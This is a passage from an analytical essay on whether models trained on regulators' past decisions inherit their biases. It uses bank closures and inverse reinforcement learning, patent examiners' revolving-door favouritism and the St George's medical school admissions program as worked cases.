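where *R*\* is the rating that the standard calls for, *b* is the leniency that all examiners share and *e* is noise. Let *u* be the part of the correct rating that does not show in the accounts but that examiners can see. A model fitted to many ratings averages out the noise, but it also misses *u*, so it predicts *R*\* − *b* − *u*. If *e* and *u* average zero, the mean squared errors are

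examiners: *b*² + Var(*e*)

model: *b*² + Var(*u*),

where Var, the variance, measures how widely a quantity is scattered. The model does better when examiners' noise has a larger variance than their private information. Goldberg's psychologists had no private information, because they saw only the test scores that the formula also used. Bank examiners read loan files and question managers, which may be why the simple accounts formula in the 2024 study lost to them.

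The term *b*² is the same in both lines. In this invented example, examiners are on average 0.3 of a grade too lenient. The standard deviation is 0.2 for the noise in their ratings and 0.1 for their private information.

| Source of squared error | Examiners | Model fitted to their ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Shared leniency | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Noise | 0.04 | 0 |
| Missing private information | 0 | 0.01 |
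| Total | 0.13 | 0.10 |

The model is more accurate than the examiners, and an agency could truthfully say so. But it is exactly as lenient as they are, and leniency makes up 90% of its error, compared with about 70% of theirs. Agarwal and colleagues say that they make no assumption about *b*. As in the comparison of state and federal examiners, the ratings alone are not enough to determine it.

European practice suggests that the shared part can be large. At the ECB, software calculates a risk score from a bank's data, and supervisors may then adjust it within set limits. According to Buch, a forthcoming ECB paper by Bobeică and Oprică finds that supervisors adjust scores in similar ways when they see the same signals, such as trouble in commercial property, and that they tend to smooth out movements in the automatic score.

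Buch sees this as evidence of shared priorities rather than personal whim, and the adjustments may well improve the scores. A model trained on the final scores would learn the adjustments because they are consistent. It would just as readily learn a shared reluctance to mark banks down, and smoothing could reflect either sound judgment or delay.

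## Bank closures: inferring what the regulator wanted

A formula fitted to past ratings reproduces examiners' leniency without explaining it. An engineer who knew why regulators had been lenient could try to remove the bad reasons and keep the good ones. Inverse reinforcement learning is designed to infer the goal behind a series of choices. Three economists used their field's version of it to study why US regulators left failing banks open.

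### The choice between closing and waiting

Kang, Lowery and Wardlaw (2015), in *The Costs of Closing Failed Banks*, modelled a regulator who decides in each period whether to close a troubled bank or wait. Closing the bank has a direct cost to the deposit insurer and other costs that the regulator perceives, "either social or personal", which could include a local credit shortage or professional embarrassment. Waiting postpones both kinds of cost but may raise the insurer's eventual bill.

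In a simplified version of such a model, the values of closing (*v*₁) and waiting (*v*₀) for a bank in condition *x* are

*v*₁(*x*) = −*C*(*x*) − *A*(*x*)

*v*₀(*x*) = *β* E[*V*(*x*′)].

*C* is the insurer's cost and *A* is all the other costs of closing. *V*(*x*′) is the value of facing the same choice next period, when the bank will be in condition *x*′. E means the average over the conditions the bank might be in. The discount factor *β*, usually a little below 1, is the weight the regulator puts on the next period.

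Regulators also react to events that never reach the data, such as a buyer's sudden interest in the bank. The model therefore adds a random amount to each value. Under the usual assumption about how these amounts vary, the probability of closure is

*P* = exp(*v*₁) / [exp(*v*₁) + exp(*v*₀)],

which can be turned round to give

ln[*P*/(1 − *P*)] = *v*₁ − *v*₀.

An analyst can calculate the left side, called the log-odds, by using the records to find the share of such banks that regulators closed. The right side is how much more the regulator valued closing than waiting.

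The value of waiting is harder to work out, because it depends on what the regulator will do next period, and the period after that. Ransom, in *Estimating Dynamic Models Without Solving Value Functions*, explains a shortcut that Hotz and Miller published in 1993, in a study of couples' decisions about having children. The value of facing the choice again equals

*V*(*x*′) = *v*₁(*x*′) − ln *P*(*x*′) + 0.577.

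The middle term measures the value of the option to wait again. If regulators would close half of such banks next period, it adds 0.69, and if they would close only 5%, it adds 3.00. The formula is especially convenient for bank closures because closing is final, so *v*₁ involves no further choices. Wardlaw made the same point in a university press release, *Study delves into regulators' decision-making in bank closures* (2015), saying that after a closure "I'm done making decisions about this bank".

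*Conditional Choice Probability Estimators* (Miller, 2023) shows the steps for a manager deciding when to replace bus engines. For banks, an analyst would first count how often regulators closed banks in each condition, and how often the banks they left open got better or worse. These counts give the value of the future choices. The analyst would then look for the costs that best reproduce the recorded closures, which takes little more than a standard regression for yes-or-no outcomes.

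### What the closure records suggested

Suppose regulators closed 5 of 100 similar weak banks in a year, so the log-odds of closure were ln(0.05/0.95), or −2.94. Suppose also that the log-odds would have been 1 if regulators had considered only the insurer's costs, including the expected cost of waiting. Their other motives must then have lowered the log-odds by 3.94, from 1 to −2.94. If each $10 million of the insurer's money changes the log-odds by 1, the regulators acted as if closing a bank had an extra cost of about $39 million.

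Without that aversion, the log-odds would be 1, and regulators would close about 73 of the 100 banks. A system trained to pursue the inferred goal would act on the aversion too. If it always picked the option with the higher inferred value, it would close none of the 100.

Kang and colleagues used FDIC data on two waves of bank closures, from 1986 to 1992 and from 2008 to 2012. They found that regulators in the first wave delayed closures partly to defer costs, giving too much weight to present costs over later ones that could be higher. Regulators were also reluctant to close the largest and smallest troubled banks, and those that held a lot of property. Political influence also affected their decisions.

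According to the press release, these problems had disappeared by the second wave, which Wardlaw attributed to regulators' efforts to correct their earlier mistakes. Congress had also required prompt corrective action in 1991, leaving regulators less discretion. A system trained on first-wave decisions would therefore learn patterns that reflect regulators' motives at the time, and those patterns might be absent from second-wave decisions.

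*When Time is Not on Our Side*, by Cole and White, is less favourable to regulators. It found that they closed banks later than the banks' own reported condition warranted, and that earlier closures would have significantly reduced the FDIC's costs. This does not necessarily conflict with the more favourable view. A regulator with no aversion to closing banks will still close them late if it expects to lose little by waiting, so a study of motives can find nothing wrong even when a study of capital finds long delays.

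### Three explanations for the same delay

The figure of 3.94 depends on what the regulators expected to happen. In the invented example, suppose that closing a bank today costs the insurer 4 units. If the regulator waits a year, the bank has a 50% chance of recovering and costing nothing, and otherwise it costs 10. Waiting therefore costs 5 on average, 1 more than closing. At least three kinds of regulator would still close only 5 banks in 100.

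| Regulator | Perceived cost of closing now | Perceived cost of waiting | Closures per 100 banks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dislikes closing banks, by 3.94 units | 7.94 | 5 | 5 |
| Believes that about 89% of them will recover | 4 | 1.06 | 5 |
| Gives next year's costs 21% of their full weight | 4 | 1.06 | 5 |

The first row also rests on the assumption that a successor would handle any closure next year. If the same regulator had to handle it and disliked it just as much, waiting would give only a 50% chance of avoiding it. The regulator's aversion would then have to be 7.89 units to produce the same five closures.

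Miller says that in the general version of the method, the analyst must already know the discount factor, the distribution of the random influences and the value of one of the options. The analyst can relax these requirements by restricting the form of the goal. In the bus example, Miller assumes that the cost of keeping an engine rises linearly with mileage, and can then estimate the discount factor along with the costs. The reliability of an estimate of how short-sighted regulators are therefore depends on restrictions of this kind.

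Regulators' beliefs present a similar problem. Miller's method treats the frequencies in the data as both the true probabilities of what happens next and the probabilities the decision-maker expected. If regulators were more hopeful than the data justified, the method would attribute their delay in closing banks to something else, such as an aversion to closures.

Such optimism is plausible. Many officials in the early 1980s thought the thrifts' losses would vanish when interest rates fell. Regulators who spared banks with a lot of property may have disliked selling it in a slump, or they may have expected prices to recover. Wardlaw's description of a regulator who can "string this troubled bank along and hope it gets better" fits either explanation.

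An analyst can learn more about a regulator's motive when it affects only some banks. *Does Political Influence Distort Banking Regulation?* (Papadimitri, Pasiouras and colleagues) compared US banks between 2000 and 2015 according to whether a politician from their home state chaired a congressional committee on banking or finance. Banks in those states were less likely to face formal regulatory action. Whether a state's politician holds such a chair has no obvious connection with the health of the state's banks, so this difference is better evidence of political influence than a general reluctance to act would be.

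But like the comparison of state and federal ratings, this one measures only the difference between two groups, here the chairs' states and the others. If regulators closed 5% of weak banks in the chairs' states and 10% elsewhere, the log-odds would be −2.94 and −2.20, and political influence would account for about 0.75 units of the aversion. The other 3.2 units would still include any political pressure common to every state, along with other causes such as fear of a panic and mistaken forecasts.

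### Why more records do not settle the goal

These examples are instances of a more general problem. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that behaviour alone can't reveal a person's goal if the observer doesn't know how rational the person is. The paper describes a person as a goal *R* and a planner *p*, which is everything that turns the goal into action, including biases and mistakes. The observer sees only the resulting behaviour, *p*(*R*).

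Any goal can explain any behaviour if we assume nothing about how the regulator acts on its goals. Suppose a regulator always leaves insolvent banks open. The regulator may want this and plan well, may have no goal and act from habit, or may want the banks closed but always choose the action that serves this goal worst. Each supposed goal can be matched with a planner, meaning a way of turning goals into actions, that produces the recorded decisions.

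Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do when several fit, does not help here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. Every explanation has to reproduce the behaviour, so none can be much shorter than a description of that behaviour. The explanation from habit adds almost nothing to that description. A realistic account of a regulator's aims, forecasts and biases would be longer, so a preference for simplicity would count against it.

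Choosing the simplest explanation also doesn't let us distinguish a goal from its opposite. If a planner *p* and a goal *R* explain the behaviour, so does a planner that reverses every goal before acting, combined with the goal −*R*. The two explanations are about equally long, but in one the regulator wants to protect the deposit insurer and in the other it wants to ruin the insurer. A system that picked the wrong explanation would do harm by pursuing the inferred goal well.

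Collecting more files does not remove the problem, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation. Even then, whatever the system does, it would fall short under at least one possible goal by at least half the worst possible shortfall.

The part about simplicity is less rigorous than the rest. Simplicity depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the true explanation is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore limit the claim to "reasonable" languages, a term nobody has defined precisely. They also accept that existing methods work well on many well-specified problems.

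In practice, nobody would conclude that bank regulators were trying to bankrupt the insurer. People rule that out with assumptions about what officials want and how they think, and Armstrong and Mindermann say that a machine needs such assumptions too. They call these assumptions normative because no amount of observed behaviour can supply them. But common sense does not settle the choice between the regulators in the table, because all of them are believable.

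Evidence other than the decisions might show whether an agency delayed closing a bank because it was too optimistic or because it wanted to wait. If staff wrote in 1988 that a bank had a 50% chance of recovery, and the agency still waited, then optimism is a poor explanation for the delay. This assumes that the forecast was sincere, and officials who want to wait have a reason to write hopeful forecasts. An agency could also give its staff practice cases, tell them to minimise the insurer's cost and measure their errors. The engineer would then have to assume that staff make the same errors with real banks.

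### When the model of the regulator is wrong

Most methods of inverse reinforcement learning avoid the impossibility result by assuming a particular planner. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) studies the three most common assumptions. Under optimality, the person always takes the best action. Under Boltzmann rationality, the person sometimes makes mistakes, but the worse an action is compared with the alternatives, the less likely they are to choose it. Under maximal causal entropy, the person balances the goal against a preference for keeping behaviour random. The simplified closure model has the same mathematical form as this third assumption.

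None of these describes people accurately, so Skalse and Abate asked which errors in the assumption are harmless. They call an error harmless if a method that makes it would still infer a goal equivalent to the true one, given unlimited data. Two goals are equivalent if they have the same best policies or, under a stricter definition, if they rank all policies in the same order.

Two goals provably rank all policies in the same order only if they differ in no more than three ways. One goal may multiply all of the other's rewards by the same positive number. It may move rewards earlier or later, with an exact adjustment for discounting. It may also shift reward between an action's possible results, as long as the action's average reward stays the same.

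From this they derive the test that the assumption is safe only if the real person behaves exactly as the assumed planner would with some equivalent goal. A regulator whose decisions are twice as random as the analyst assumes passes the test. Every inferred cost is half its true size, but the aversion is still 3.94 times the insurer's advantage from closing, and the best decision is the same.

The optimistic regulator in the table wants only to save the insurer money, but behaves like a realistic regulator with an aversion of 3.94. For a bank with a 50% chance of recovery, the goal of saving money favors closure, while the goal that includes the aversion favors waiting. An analyst who wrongly assumes the regulator's forecasts are realistic will infer the second goal instead of the first, however many files there are.

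In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate studied how far the inferred goal can be from the true one, looking separately at small errors in the observed behaviour and wrong values for the planner's parameters. The closure formula shows why small errors matter for rare decisions. If the recorded closure rate is 1% when the true rate is 5%, the inferred aversion rises from 3.94 to 5.60. The same four-point error, from 50% to 46%, raises it by only 0.16. If the archive holds no closures for some kind of bank, the formula gives an infinite aversion.

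Many kinds of decision appear only rarely in regulatory archives. A missing closure or a misdated order could therefore greatly change the inferred goal, even if the same error barely changed the apparent accuracy of a model that only predicted closures.

Researchers can use inverse reinforcement learning to reproduce behaviour or to understand it, and Skalse and Abate point out that the true goal matters much less for reproducing it. A wrong goal that correctly predicts regulators' decisions is good enough for imitation, but it becomes a problem when conditions change or an engineer edits the goal.

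### Water regulators in California

Unequal treatment can look like favouritism when the real reason for it is missing from the model. In *Understanding Disparities in Punishment* (2021), Karam Kang (not Ari Kang of the closure study) and Silveira studied the enforcement of water pollution rules in California, where state regulators often punished similar violations differently. Kang and Silveira describe two possible reasons. Regulators may use their expertise to put effort where it does the most good, or they may serve private interests because of capture, corruption or lack of dedication.

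In their model, polluters choose how much to spend on complying, and regulators choose penalties with that response in mind. They estimated the model using California's move to stricter enforcement during the study period. They focused on wastewater treatment plants, which accounted for 73% of violations.

Kang and Silveira found that most of the differences in punishment came from differences in polluters' compliance costs rather than in regulators' preferences. In a 2018 draft, they had estimated that if regulators applied the same preferences to every polluter, disparities in penalties would fall by at most 15%. In the published version, they also found that taking away regulators' freedom to adjust punishments to the polluter would raise enforcement costs and lead some polluters to comply less.

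In an invented example, one plant can fix a leak for $3,000, and another needs $8,000 to fix the same kind of leak. Each makes the repair only if the fine would cost more. A regulator who knows this threatens the first with a $4,000 fine and the second with a $9,000 fine, and both comply. An analyst who sees only the leaks and the fines would infer that the regulator favours the first plant. If an engineer removed the supposed favouritism by setting every fine at $6,500, the second plant would pay it and keep leaking. Setting every fine at $9,000 would stop both leaks, but larger fines may be harder for the regulator to impose.

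Like the comparisons between bank examiners, this result cannot reveal leniency that everyone received. It also depends on the model of how polluters respond, just as the closure estimates depend on what regulators expected.

### Deleting the bad motives

Inferring a goal is appealing because an engineer can then edit it. In the closure example, the obvious edit is to delete the aversion of 3.94 and train the system on what is left.

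Sometimes this works even if the explanation is wrong. Suppose the regulators were optimistic, but the engineer blames aversion, removes it and gives the system the true recovery rate of 50%. The system will favour closure by 1 unit, as it would if aversion had been the real cause.

The edit does harm if the regulators' forecasts were reasonable. Suppose 89% of weak banks had recovered in earlier downturns, but only 50% did in this one because property prices collapsed. Regulators who expected 89% to recover had no aversion to closing banks. The engineer, who knows only the latest episode, would mistakenly infer one and delete it. In the next ordinary downturn, the system would close banks at a cost of 4 units each when waiting would have cost about 1.

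The engineer also has to recalculate the value of waiting. The original estimate relied on how often regulators in the records closed banks in later periods, and a system without their aversion to closures would close banks more often. Ransom notes that this shortcut can't be used here, because nobody has observed how often a regulator without the aversion closes banks. If the system can be trusted to close a bank next year, a year's delay is less dangerous, and the insurer's advantage from closing now might fall from 1 unit to 0.5. The probability of closure after the edit would then be 62% rather than 73%.

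Regulators can also have good reasons to avoid closing banks, which makes the problem harder. Kang and colleagues' category of other costs includes social costs as well as personal ones. A large bank's failure can spread to other banks, and Correia and colleagues found that strict supervision in the 2008 crisis reduced lending in the short term. The closure rate shows only the combined effect of these motives, so the engineer has to decide how much to attribute to each, and the result of the edit depends on that decision.

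| Part of the 3.94 units that the engineer keeps | Log-odds after the edit | Probability of closure | System that always takes the better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | −2.94 | 5% | Waits |
| 2.44, as concern about wider damage | −1.44 | 19% | Waits |
| 1.50, as concern about wider damage | −0.50 | 38% | Waits |
| None | 1.00 | 73% | Closes |

In the last row, the system's only goal is to minimise the insurer's cost. An engineer could have specified that goal without studying any past decisions. Inferring a goal from those decisions is useful only if some of the regulators' other motives are worth keeping, and someone then has to say which ones.

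US law gives part of an answer. Since the 1990s, Congress has required regulators to deal with a failed bank in the way that costs the insurance fund least. This rule governs how they sell or wind up the bank, not when they close it, but it suggests that the fund's cost should come first. Kress argues in *"Least-Cost" Resolution* that this is a mistake. Kress writes that the fund's costs are not taxpayers' money and nobody can predict them accurately, and that the rule leaves out other important factors and has made the financial system more concentrated and less stable. A sympathetic review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, says there is "no obvious reason" to treat the fund's cost as a proxy for the political trade-offs in a bank failure. It adds that the broader test Kress wants would need much stronger oversight of the FDIC's decisions.

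If Kress is right, some of what is classed as aversion in the closure model belongs in the goal. But a regulator protecting a politician's friends can also appeal to the wider public interest, which is one reason to prefer a narrow cost test. Choosing between a narrow cost test and a broader public-interest test is a political decision, and an engineer who deletes a term from the inferred goal makes that decision for the agency.

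The public may also object when leniency disappears. *Man vs. Machine* (Browne, Gazze and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in Fresno, California, that randomly assigned households to have their compliance with water-saving rules checked by inspectors or automatically by smart meters. Automatic enforcement raised the share of households punished from 0.1% to 14%, and cut violations by 17% and summer water use by 3%.

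The old rate of 0.1% was low partly because inspectors couldn't see every violation, and a system that inferred the city's goal from its penalty records could have mistaken this for tolerance. But residents had got used to the low rate, whatever its cause. Complaints rose by 1,102%, and the city cancelled automatic enforcement.

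## Patent examiners and their future employers

Bank records rarely show why a regulator was lenient. At the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO), an examiner's next job is a clue to the reason. Many patent examiners leave to work for law firms whose applications they used to judge, an example of the revolving door. The office's decisions are public and engineers already train models on them, so a motive that isn't recorded in any file could still affect a model.

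### Grants to future employers

A patent gives an inventor the temporary right to stop others from using an invention. The claims in a patent application define what the patent would cover. An examiner compares them with earlier inventions, known as prior art, and rejects claims that are not new or would have been obvious. Applicants usually respond by narrowing their claims, and the exchange continues until the examiner allows some of them or the applicant gives up.

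Most applicants pay a law firm to handle this. The cover page of the office's letters lists the firm's name beside the examiner's but does not list the inventor's employer. These firms like to hire former examiners and pay them well. An examiner with two years' experience earns roughly $75,000 to $104,000 a year, while a new patent attorney can earn up to $160,000. Supervisors have to approve junior examiners' decisions, but they are busy and rarely object.

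Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, linked about a million applications from late 2001 to 2015 to the official lists of people licensed to represent applicants. About 63% of the applications led to a patent. Examiners who later joined the profession handled 7% of them, and 29% came from firms that hired at least one examiner. The main equation was, in essence,

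*G* = *a* + *f* + *t* + *βH* + *ε*,

where *G* is 1 if the applicant got a patent and 0 if not, *a*, *f* and *t* are constants for each examiner, firm and year, and *ε* is chance. *H* is 1 if the firm later hired that examiner.

In an invented example, most examiners grant 60% of firm A's applications and 66% of firm B's. An examiner who will later join B grants 62% of A's and 77% of B's. This examiner is generally 2 points more generous, and B's applications do 6 points better with most examiners, so one would expect the examiner to grant 68% of B's. The actual rate is 9 points higher, and that difference is *β*.

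The actual estimate was 8.5 points, and estimates with fewer adjustments were as high as 11.9. Examiners were also more lenient with other firms close to their future employer, where they might have hoped to work.

| Firm that filed the application | Extra chance of a patent |
|---|---|
| The examiner's future employer | 8.5 points |
| The same, comparing only firms that hired examiners | 7.6 points |
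| Another firm in the future employer's ZIP code | 5.0 points |
| Another firm elsewhere in the same city | 2.3 points |

Examiners could not have produced this pattern by picking easy cases from firms they liked, because the office assigns applications within each technical unit roughly at random. But an examiner might honestly come to think well of a firm's work, approve more of its applications and then apply for a job there.

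Tabakovic and Wollmann ran two further tests of whether examiners were trying to please prospective employers. The extra leniency towards future employers averaged 16 points in years of strong job growth and 7.4 in weak ones, as one would expect if examiners favoured firms that had jobs to offer. Examiners who later left the office also granted more patents to firms near their old colleges, which they had attended before they judged any applications. People tend to look for work near places they know. Local loyalty is an unlikely explanation, because examiners who stayed at the office did not favour firms near their colleges.

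The favoured patents also seem to be weaker. Other patents cited them 21% to 27% less often than comparable ones. Examination usually adds about 65 words to a patent's shortest independent claim, which narrows it, but examiners added 11 to 14 fewer words for future employers. (The claims data contain errors, so this result is less certain.)

The fall in citations is larger than the extra grants can easily explain. Those grants make up about 11% to 15% of the patents that future employers received from these examiners, so the average would fall by no more than that even if nobody cited them. The citation estimates are imprecise enough that the true fall could be as small as 11% to 15%. Citations also measure a patent's influence better than they measure whether the examiner should have granted it.

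None of this requires a bargain between the examiner and the firm. *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* (De Chiara and Schwarz, 2023) points out that bribery needs an explicit agreement, while the revolving door can work through past behaviour and industry norms. There may be no incriminating email for an auditor to find, or for an engineer to use to label the decision as biased.

### When ambition makes regulators stricter

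A regulator who wants a job in industry could instead try to impress employers by being tough. In *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC’s Enforcement Outcomes?*, deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014) studied 336 lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets. The lawyers worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007, and 31% of the lawyers later joined private law firms.

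SEC lawyers who later joined firms that specialised in defending clients against the SEC had been the more aggressive prosecutors. Damages were 28% higher when the lawyer's future employer was at the 75th percentile of specialisation rather than the median, and criminal proceedings and charges against the chief executive were about 7% more likely. These firms apparently wanted people who knew how to win such cases. This fits the finding that state bank examiners rated banks more strictly, relative to federal examiners, in US states where they left more often for finance jobs.

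deHaan and colleagues also found some signs of favours. Enforcement was weaker on some measures when lawyers bound for specialist firms worked in Washington, close to senior officials, or joined firms with many former SEC staff. The study covers only cases that the SEC chose to bring, and an easy way to help a future employer's client is never to file one. An investigator at the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, raised a similar objection in The New York Times' *Study Casts Doubt Revolving Door Hurts SEC*, saying that the group had found contacts between current and former staff long before litigation. Cox and Thomas (2019), in *Revolving Elites*, called the research on SEC staff inconclusive.

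The SEC and patent results can both be right. The main SEC result compares lawyers with one another, whereas the patent study compares how the same examiner treated different firms. Someone can work hard to build a reputation and still go easy on a likely employer. Patents that departing examiners granted to other firms received 6% to 9% more citations than patents granted by their colleagues, which suggests good judgment. But the departing examiners' overall grant rate was also about 4.5 percentage points higher, so they were not generally strict.

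An engineer therefore cannot assume that career ambition always biases decisions towards leniency. Deleting the files of everyone who left for industry might remove favours at the patent office, but it could also remove some of the toughest enforcement at the SEC.

### Patent decisions as training data

*The Harvard USPTO Patent Dataset* (Suzgun, Melas-Kyriazi and colleagues, 2022) presents 4.5 million patent applications filed between 2004 and 2018 and introduces the task of predicting an application's outcome from its text. It labels an application "accepted" if the office issued a patent, and "rejected" if an examiner rejected it at least once and the applicant then abandoned it. The label therefore depends partly on how long the applicant was willing to keep paying to pursue the application.

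In tests with equal numbers of accepted and rejected applications, where guessing would score 50%, no model exceeded 64%. The best result came from a simple method based on which words appeared in the claims. The models' input did not include the prior art, which an examiner needs in order to decide whether an invention is new.

Later datasets include more of the examiner's work. *PANORAMA* (Lim, Nam and colleagues, 2025) contains 8,143 records with the cited prior art and the reasons for rejection. In one task, models had to say whether a claim was not new, was obvious or should be allowed, and the examiner's decision counted as the right answer. Three small models scored between 15 and 29 before training on examiners' decisions and between 48 and 52 afterward, while random guessing scored about 32. The dataset doesn't include examiners' reasons for allowing claims, so a model gets less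 information about a favour than about a refusal.

*PatRe* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested models on writing the examiner's letters in 480 cases. No model matched the examiner's decision more than 53% of the time, although most were small or older and the best current models may do better. A model with poor accuracy can still inherit bias, because it can learn that one group gets more patents while predicting individual cases badly.

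Patent outcomes have also served as rewards. Lee (2024), in *InstructPatentGPT*, trained reward models to score claims from granted patents above claims from published applications, then used those scores to train a model that writes claims. The reward models told the two kinds apart 70% to 77% of the time. Most of the applications were earlier versions of the same patents, so the reward models mainly learned how examination changes a claim. If examiners demand less narrowing from future employers, the granted versions will include some claims broader than they should be.

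The patent office's own AI tools mostly search for prior art. According to IPWatchdog's *The USPTO’s AI Agenda* (2026), examiners have had a tool for finding similar documents since at least 2022, and a newer pilot sends applicants up to ten relevant documents before examination. In March 2026, officials said examiners would get more tools for search and pre-examination work within weeks (Robertson, *USPTO rolls out advanced AI tools as hiring ramps back up*, 2026).

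Search tools can inherit leniency too if engineers train them on examiners' citations. An examiner who would rather not find a problem may stop searching early, and a model could then learn to treat the documents the examiner missed as irrelevant. Higham, Kotula and colleagues (2026) have published about 850,000 examiner citations.

Appeals provide only a partial reference standard for examiners' decisions. *PILOT-Bench* (2026) turns the decisions of the office's appeal board into a test for language models, and the software company DeepIP says in *Inside the AI-Enabled Patent Office* that it trains on such decisions to flag one type of legal risk. These appeals come from applicants whose claims an examiner rejected, so they can show that an examiner was too strict but not that one was too lenient, because a firm that received an undeserved patent has no reason to appeal.

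### How the motive could reach a model

The examiner's next job comes after the decision, so it cannot be an input, and a model would need stand-ins for it. The Harvard dataset's published list of fields omits the law firm's name but includes the attorney's docket number, whose format may identify the firm. The list also includes the inventors' names and cities and the examiner's identity. Suzgun and colleagues warn that models could pick up biases from information about inventors and from the size of the applicant, but they do not examine the revolving door.

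Deleting the names of applicants and examiners, as Wang and colleagues did, may not be enough, because a law firm's habits in drafting claims could still identify it. Other programs have copied human bias through such indirect clues, though nobody seems to have shown this for bias that comes from examiners' job prospects.

Even a vague label can affect a model's decisions. In *The Patent Lottery*, Jang, Zidny and colleagues (2026) prompted a language model to judge 100 appealed cases as 14 examiners with different traits, none of which concerned a future employer. Examiners described as senior reached favourable decisions 6.4 percentage points more often than neutral ones, although the instructions did not say what effect seniority should have. The senior examiners made only 200 decisions, so part of the gap could be chance.

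A model that learned the revolving-door effect would probably learn a diluted version. Departing examiners handled about 7% of applications. Even if all of them gave one hiring firm the full 8.5 extra points, the firm's overall grant rate would rise by only 7% of 8.5, or about 0.6 points. The true figure is probably lower, because each examiner joins only one firm. Training on files from boom years, when the effect averaged 16 points, would raise the upper limit from 0.6 to about 1.1 points.

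A model that recognised the firm but not the examiner would spread the small advantage that some examiners gave the firm over all of its applications, including those that a neutral examiner would have judged. The survey *Natural Language Processing in the Patent Domain* (2024) suggests that unbiased automation could make outcomes depend less on the examiner. A model could reduce that dependence and still retain an average of the examiners' favours.

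A model that was also given the examiner's identity could learn the full effect for a particular examiner and firm. That would help it predict old decisions, but that pairing would not appear in new cases once the examiner had left. The model could do more lasting harm by learning a general pattern, such as that junior examiners are lenient with large firms nearby.

Other differences between law firms could easily make a gap of 0.6 points hard to detect. In Tabakovic and Wollmann's data, Finnegan Henderson, which hired the most examiners, got patents for 54% of its applications, while Harrity & Harrity, which also hired many, got them for 88%.

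### A test that nobody seems to have run

A direct test would compare a model's predictions for firms that hired patent examiners with its predictions for firms that did not. The lists of licensed practitioners show which firms hired examiners. An engineer would match the two groups' applications by technical unit, filing year, length of claims and size of applicant, then check whether the model gave the hiring firms a higher chance of a patent.

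A gap between hiring and non-hiring firms would not prove that the model had learned favours, because hiring firms may write better applications. To separate the two explanations, the engineer could train a second model without any decisions by departing examiners, and remove the same number of other files at random from the first model's data. The office assigns cases almost at random, so the remaining examiners should have seen applications of similar quality from each firm. If the gap was smaller in the second model, the difference would be an estimate of the leniency the first had learned.

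At a grant rate of 63%, the test would need about 52,000 applications in each group for a gap of 0.6 points to be twice the standard error. The public archive is large enough, since hiring firms filed nearly 300,000 of the applications that Tabakovic and Wollmann studied.

No published study appears to have run either version. The evidence that examiners favoured future employers is strong, but it is an untested inference that a patent model would inherit this favouritism.

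If the test did find inherited leniency, leaving out the departing examiners' decisions would remove only about 7% of the archive. But an engineer can identify those examiners only after they leave, so any favours in the newest files would remain.

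## A medical school and a city health department: programs that copied human decisions

Two older programs that were put into use are known to have copied human habits, though nobody has shown that a patent model inherits examiners' favours. A London medical school used a program to choose which applicants to interview, and it copied a bias that the school's selectors shared. Chicago's health department used a model to decide which restaurants to inspect first. The model learned how strict different inspectors were and scored restaurants partly on that.

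### How St George's automated its selectors

Around 1980, St George's Hospital Medical School received at least 2,000 applications a year for about 150 places. Selectors rejected roughly three-quarters of the applicants from the written form alone. About 70% of those they interviewed got an offer, so the first screening decided most applications.

Geoffrey Franglen, the vice-dean, who was also a selector, wanted to save staff this work and remove inconsistencies between them. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, he studied how he and his colleagues screened applicants and wrote a program to do it the same way. He wrote the rules by hand, but his aim was the same as in imitation learning. He adjusted the program until it closely matched the selection panel. In 1979 the panel and the program both graded that year's applicants and agreed 90% to 95% of the time. By 1982 the program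 did all the initial screening.

The application form had no question about race, so the program inferred it from the applicant's surname and place of birth. An applicant could lose 15 points for having a non-European name, and women lost three on average.

In *a racist episode a necessary reminder*, Collier (2020), then a senior lecturer at the school, recalls that a junior administrator, William Evans, raised concerns in 1984 and was told to keep them confidential. A senior committee reviewed the program and saw nothing wrong. When staff questioned the use of names and birthplaces, Franglen replied that the rules came from data on earlier admissions and would have only a marginal effect.

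In November 1986 Collier walked past an office where Evans was processing applications and saw questions about sex and ethnicity on the screen. He asked Evans to enter one applicant as a white man. The score was 19, low enough for an interview. Evans then changed the same applicant to a non-Caucasian woman, and the score rose to 37, which meant rejection. The 18-point increase equals the sum of the two reported penalties.

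Collier and a colleague, Aggrey Burke, reported the school to the Commission for Racial Equality, which enforced Britain's race relations law. In February 1988 the Commission found that the school had discriminated by race and sex. This discrimination may have denied interviews to as many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year. The school tried to trace those affected and offered places to three people it had rejected.

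### Why agreement was the wrong test

Franglen was right that the rules came from past decisions. In *A Blot on the Profession* (British Medical Journal, 1988), Lowry and Macpherson wrote that the program was "merely reflecting" bias already in the system. The school had taken the program's close agreement with the panel as proof that the program could replace it. But the panel was biased, so a program could match it closely only by copying much of the bias.

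A fair program could have done worse on this test than a biased one. Suppose a panel screens 2,000 applicants for a fixed number of interviews, and bias makes it reject 60 people it should have invited. Those 60 interviews go to other applicants, so the bias changes 120 decisions. An engineer tests two programs against the panel's decisions. Each differs from the panel in 100 other cases because of errors unrelated to bias, but only the first penalises applicants for their names and sex.

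| Program | Agreement with the actual panel | Agreement with an unbiased panel |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the bias | 95% | 89% |
| Leaves out the bias | 89% | 95% |

A school that chose between the programs by how often each agreed with its own panel would pick the biased one. The fair program's agreement rate would fall just below the range that St George's regarded as a success.

High agreement is also easier to reach than it sounds. The panel rejected about three-quarters of applicants, so a program that rejected everyone would have agreed with it about 75% of the time. Lowry and Macpherson describe the 90–95% figure as a correlation between the two sets of gradings, which differs from the share of matching decisions. A correlation would stay the same if the program marked every applicant five points more harshly than the panel did.

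The program may well have removed the inconsistencies that worried Franglen. It would then have applied the same penalty to every applicant with a non-European name, including any whom a tired or generous selector might have let through.

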